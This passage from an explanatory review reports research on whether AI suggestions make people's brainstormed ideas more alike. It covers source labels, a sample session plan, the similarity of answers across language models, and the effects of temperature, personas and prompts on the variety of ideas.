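In the plastic pollution experiment, half the people who received suggestions saw them under the heading "AI-generated ideas" and half under "Ideas from others". People who saw the AI heading wrote solutions closer to the suggestions (a mean distance of 0.61 against 0.73) and also felt more influenced by them. But labels had no overall effect in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

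The two studies asked slightly different questions. Fan and colleagues compared two claims about the source, because "Ideas from others" is also a label, and a false one. Their participants may have trusted an AI more than unknown people about plastic waste. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed much shorter ideas, mixed with human-written ones. In Fan and colleagues' study, 64% of those who saw the false heading suspected an AI. Some people interviewed afterwards said the AI label had made them more critical, although the group that saw it kept closer to the suggestions overall.

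Hiding the source might reduce copying, but it would mislead participants, and many would probably guess which ideas came from the AI. Labels also let the organiser see this later. But people may favour an idea because of its label. To check, the organiser can ask two or three people who weren't at the session to make their own shortlist from the full list, with the labels removed. If the group's shortlist has a much larger share of AI ideas than theirs, the labels may have influenced the group, but so may other things, such as its discussion.

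### A plan for one session

Suppose 12 people have 80 minutes to think of uses for an empty shop. Each use must cost under $1,000 and appeal to people over 60. In the plan below, "tested" means an experiment compared the step with an alternative, usually in a different task, and "inferred" means the step is a reasonable guess from related results.

| Minutes | Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
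| 0–5 | Explain the brief and ask for ideas that nobody else in the room will have. | Inferred | Jo and Raghavan tested a reward for originality, not a simple request. |
| 5–15 | Everyone writes at least three ideas alone, with the AI closed. | Tested | *Timing Matters* found more ownership and less overlap with the AI. |
| 15–35 | People may open the AI when they want it. | Tested, unclear benefit | Siangliulue and colleagues found no significant advantage over a schedule. |
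| During this time | The AI asks about the person's own ideas before it suggests any. | Partly tested | *Partnering with Generative AI* tested questions for developing one idea, not a whole list. |
| During this time | Each person's AI starts from a different prompt, and its ideas carry a label. | Inferred | The combination is untested, and results on labels differ. |
| 35–40 | Everyone does something unrelated. | Tested, mixed results | Kohn and Smith found a large benefit after people had read typical human ideas. |
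| 40–50 | Everyone adds ideas alone, with the AI closed. | Inferred | Kohn and Smith's participants also continued without new examples, but they had not used an AI. |
| 50–65 | The group merges duplicates and chooses three ideas that meet the brief. The AI adds no new ones. | Partly tested | In *Too Late to Prune*, AI before the choice beat AI only during it, but AI throughout did equally well. |
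| 65–80 | The group develops the three ideas and asks the AI for objections. | Inferred | Bouter and Saunders found no significant benefit from disagreement. |

Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, and steps that help separately may not help together. For example, people who have just written three ideas may find questions about them tedious. If time is short, the break and the second solo period are the easiest steps to drop. The first solo period is worth keeping even if it lasts only five minutes, because it leaves a record of what people thought before they saw any suggestions.

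The organiser should save each person's list at minutes 15, 35 and 50, along with everything the AI showed them. If the lists from minute 15 cover more categories than an equal number of ideas added between minutes 15 and 35, the AI may have narrowed the search, although people may also have used up their most varied ideas first. To distinguish these explanations, the organiser could randomly choose six of the 12 people to continue without AI until minute 35 and compare the two halves. With six people in each half, only a very large difference would be convincing, but repeating the comparison with other groups would make it more informative.

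## Making the suggestions themselves more varied

The plan for the empty shop starts each person's AI from a different prompt. Otherwise, 12 people would probably type much the same brief into the same chatbot and get similar suggestions. Each conversation is separate, so nothing steers the model away from an idea it has just given someone else. To make the suggestions more varied, an organiser could give people different models, make the answers more random or rewrite the prompts. Researchers have tested all three, but usually on lists that models wrote without people using the suggestions.

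### Different models, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 language models and 102 people three creativity tests. In one, the alternate uses task, they listed uses for objects such as a fork and a hammer. In another, they started from a word such as "snow" and added up to 20 more, each following from the one before. In the third, they named ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. Models from the same developer may resemble each other, so the main comparison used one model from each of seven developers. The table shows embedding distances, where a higher number means more original or more varied answers.

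| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A typical model was about as original as a typical person, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's. Phrasing explains only part of this similarity. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the alternate uses task, answers from different models were still closer together (a distance of 0.71) than answers from different people (0.85).

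Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases.

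Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this claim of convergence and found it overstated. They also analysed 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90% mentioned a river. But as they point out, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on other tasks, as did Deng and colleagues, whose category counts also showed much less variety in GPT-4o's ideas than in people's.

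### Where the similarity begins

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several things that could make models from rival companies give similar answers: overlapping collections of web text, similar designs, the shared goal of predicting the next word, and similar later training. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage of training at which the similarity appears. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer requests. Next comes instruction tuning, in which they train it on examples of requests with good answers. They may then train it on pairs of answers ranked by quality, and finally reward it for answers that a program can check.

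Fortier and colleagues sent Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to versions of four models saved after each of the later stages of training. After instruction tuning, the average similarity between answers was above 0.7 for most requests, and the stages that followed raised it only modestly. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform answers from one stage to the next.

To see whether the examples used in instruction tuning caused this, they trained a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model still favored one comparison for every topic except hope. They then added one metaphor per topic and trained the model again. The added metaphor's comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers if it had already been the most common, and in 1% to 12% if it had been the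 sixth most common. Adding metaphors about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

The base models could produce uniform answers even without this training. When Fortier and colleagues had Llama 3.1 complete a plain sentence about time, it produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river.

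Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and strengthen existing patterns but cannot introduce new ones. The claim that it cannot introduce new ones is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from just five to seven copies. The evidence is also limited to metaphors on five topics, and the training experiments used one fairly small model. Qwen3, a recent base model, already had some chatbot habits. It needed less prompting than the other models to give uniform answers, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its original training text may have contained more chatbot-style writing. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that adding a few unusual examples to later training would be enough to make suggestions more varied.

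They also give an organiser some reason for optimism, because the base model's less common associations did not disappear. When the examples in the prompt were about nature, the metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog.

### Switching models or raising the temperature

Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that giving each person a different model would add little variety. On a longer version of the alternate uses task, the mean distance between unrelated models was 0.445, compared with 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama.

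Using different models can add more variety on some topics than the average suggests. With the same "happy to help" prompt, the base model OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, while Llama chose a river in 87%. Two people who both used Llama would therefore get the same comparison at least 76% of the time (0.87 × 0.87). If one used Llama and the other OLMo, they would match at most 24% of the time. For doubt, however, both models most often chose a shadow, so using both would have added less variety. An organiser can check whether the models' answers differ before a session by sending the brief to each model ten times and comparing the results.

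Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next words. At temperature T, each word's probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model has three possible next words: a common one (90%), an unusual one (9%) and one that makes no sense (1%). Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The unusual word becomes more than twice as likely, but the senseless one becomes about seven times as likely. If every word in a 30-word idea carried the same risk, the chance of at least one senseless word would rise from 26% to 90%.

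Deng and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of category combinations its ideas covered from 89 to 97, while people's ideas covered 209. At 2, the text was often too garbled to categorise. Wenger and Kenett also found that higher temperatures added variety but soon produced gibberish, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. When Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with a rule that discards relatively unlikely words, 61% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

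### Personas and a second draft

Deng and colleagues give two reasons why a model's ideas lack variety. The first is that every session starts from the same general knowledge, whereas each person knows different things. A birdwatcher and a software engineer, for example, will probably begin with different fitness products. The second is fixation within a session. If a model's first idea is a device that tracks progress, the next few may be tracking devices too, because the first idea is now part of the text the model is continuing.

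The researchers tested a prompt for each problem. To vary the starting point, they gave each session a persona. Some personas were ordinary people drawn at random from a large collection, such as a small business owner in Memphis who distrusts IT services, and another was a well-known fitness entrepreneur. To reduce fixation, they used a three-step procedure, often called chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expanded them into full ideas.

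Ninety-nine people, and 99 sessions in each condition, produced ten ideas each for fitness products. A language model sorted every idea by health goal, psychological need and type of product, giving 810 possible combinations. The table shows how many combinations each set of about 990 ideas covered. The last column gives the average number of new categories each further idea added to a list. A low number indicates fixation.

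| Source of the ideas | Combinations, GPT-4o | Combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol | New categories per idea, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no special prompt | 89 | 68 | 1.02 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 172 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 0.88 |
| Three-step procedure | 162 | 144 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary personas and three steps | 264 | 263 | 1.07 |
| People | 208 | 208 | 1.02 |

Ordinary personas brought GPT-4o up to the human level of variety, but each session then stayed closer to its starting point. Adding the three-step procedure corrected this, and GPT-4o with both prompts covered more combinations than people did. The procedure did not help people. In samples of 83, people who revised their own titles covered 184 combinations, people who only listed ideas covered 196, and GPT-4o with both prompts covered 240.

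Whether the model's ideas were more varied than people's depends on the measure. On the embedding measure that Doshi and Hauser used, people's ideas were the most varied, scoring 11.6 against 10.1 for GPT-4o with both prompts. The category result deserves more weight because it depends less on wording, but it is safer to conclude that the model's ideas were about as varied as people's than that they were more varied. The study also doesn't establish how the prompts affect usefulness and feasibility. In the three-step sessions, the model wrote all ten ideas at once, whereas in the others it wrote one at a time. When it also wrote one at a time in the three-step sessions, the gain over personas alone was smaller.

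The evidence that GPT-4o becomes fixated without a persona is weaker than it looks. About one new category per idea implies that a ten-idea list from a single session covers roughly 12 categories, whereas the first ideas from ten separate sessions covered only 8.7 on average. If earlier ideas in a conversation narrowed the later ones, the single session should have produced less variety than the ten separate ones. Having its previous ideas in the conversation seems, on balance, to have helped the model avoid repetition. With ordinary personas, a single session covered fewer categories than ten first ideas did (about 11 compared with 14), which fits fixation on the persona.

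With GPT-5.6 Sol, ten separate first ideas covered just 4.2 categories, so people who each open a fresh chat and ask for one idea will probably get very similar ones. An organiser would do better to request one long list and divide it among the group.

### Asking for unusual ideas

Telling a model to be creative is easier than writing personas. Wenger and Kenett's strongest instruction asked for novel and bold answers and promised the model $200 for the highest score. On the alternate uses task, this instruction raised the distance between different models' answers from 0.46 to 0.58, well short of the 0.74 between people's answers. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.49, so some of the gain may come from any departure from the usual instructions.

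Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote a request for a metaphor in five ways, for instance by addressing the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and tested 15 models on 12 topics. All five versions made the answers more varied on most embedding measures. With the most effective versions, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and about twice as many answers were too unclear to classify. Much of the added variety may therefore be in the wording rather than the ideas.

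In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of prompts. They wrote 81 briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or improving the way people buy train tickets online, and made six more versions of each by adding an adjective. They gave every version to five models, using 25 different prompts. Some prompts followed established creativity methods, including SCAMPER, and four were designed for AI. They used one of these four to ask for "wild, futuristic, or playful directions".

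Short prompts of this kind produced some of the most novel ideas, often beating prompts that gave the model an elaborate method to follow. Surprising adjectives in the brief also raised novelty, but they made the ideas within a list less varied. The five models still produced ideas similar to one another's and heavily skewed towards digital technology.

The novelty scores need careful reading because Carichon and colleagues defined novelty as distance from the ideas that two plain control prompts had produced. This gave every other prompt an advantage, since the control prompts were partly being compared with their own output. All the scores came from automatic measures, and the experiment had no human group, so it cannot show whether people would have been more varied on the same briefs. It does show why a striking suggestion does not protect against homogenization, since everyone receives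 the same wild idea if the prompt leads every model to it.

### Showing people which answers are common

Someone using a chatbot normally sees one answer and cannot tell how many other people would get the same one. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built an interface that shows this. It sends the user's request to a model 12 times, calculates the centre of the answers' embeddings and draws a map marking the zone where the answers cluster. The user can move a slider to get text further from that zone. The program generates this text by subtracting a small model's word scores from a larger model's, which makes words that both would choose less likely, and by penalising phrases that recurred in the 12 answers. It also excludes very improbable words, because the text became incoherent without that limit.

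In the brainstorming tests, text from a strong setting was 119% further from the centre than the model's ordinary answers. Across all types of task, the increase ranged from 85% to 167%, which the paper's summary calls a gain in "semantic diversity". But the new texts could all have moved in the same direction, as could those in the question-led exchanges about car features. In creative writing, the distance from the centre grew by 85%, while the variety among the new texts grew by about 23% (from 0.40 to 0.49).

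Sixteen people who regularly used AI for creative work then rated texts from four settings. On a five-point scale, they rated texts from the strong setting 3.6 for usefulness and the ordinary answers 3.1. Each setting supplied only one text per task, so a few good or bad texts could account for much of the difference. The participants did not write with the tool, and Khan and Wester did not measure the participants' own ideas.

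Before anyone explained the map, only four of the 16 participants understood that the yellow zone marked common answers, while six thought it marked the best ones. A display meant to steer people away from common ideas could therefore steer them towards those ideas. A plain label such as "many people will get this answer" would be safer for an organiser to use than a highlighted area.

### When people used more varied suggestions

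The experiments above measured what models wrote, not whether more varied suggestions lead to more varied human ideas. The preprint *GenAI Personas Increase Ideation Diversity* (2025) tested this by extending Doshi and Hauser's story experiment to give people more varied suggestions. It proposes that the original stories became more alike because one simple prompt had produced all the suggested plots, not because writers had help from AI.

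In the published version, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, ten AI personas first produced 300 story plots, and the researchers used embeddings to confirm that the plots were varied. Participants then wrote stories with or without access to the plots. People given the plots wrote stories about as varied as those of people who wrote alone, and there was some evidence that the stories were more varied when each writer received a single plot.

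This is the best evidence here that changing the suggestions can prevent homogenization in what people write. However, it covers only short stories, and the experiment may have missed a small loss of diversity. The original result also came from a separate experiment with different participants, which may account for some of the difference. A stricter test would randomly assign writers to receive plots from either the simple prompt or the personas, with the same model and instructions for both groups.

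### A varied list and a uniform pool

Varied suggestions can still lead to uniform ideas if many people choose the same one. Suppose an AI shows everyone the same ten uses for the empty shop, including a tea room, and each person picks one. If q is the share of people who pick each idea, the chance that two people pick the same idea is the sum of the squared shares, Σ q². If all ten are equally popular, the chance is 10%. If 60% of people pick the tea room and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, it is 38%. With only three equally popular ideas it would be 33%, so a longer, more varied list can produce a more uniform pool of ideas.

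Giving everyone a different list does not stop them from all submitting the tea room if it is on every list. If ten people each see five ideas, four that nobody else has and the tea room, the lists contain 41 different ideas, but all ten people could still submit the tea room. Measuring only the variety of the lists would then make the method look successful.

People's tastes differ, which should limit the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge which of two answers to an open-ended request was better, and the judges often disagreed. But when a brief has clear requirements, people have similar reasons for their choices. If only one of the ten ideas is obviously affordable and suitable for people over 60, most of the group may choose it.

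An organiser can prevent identical choices by giving each person different suggestions. For 12 people, the organiser could ask the model for 60 short titles in one conversation, have it revise any that are similar, remove the remaining duplicates and give each person five. Nobody has tested this procedure with people, and two participants could still turn "tea room" and "seed library" into the same community centre. The organiser should therefore count the different ideas on the final lists rather than the different suggestions handed out.
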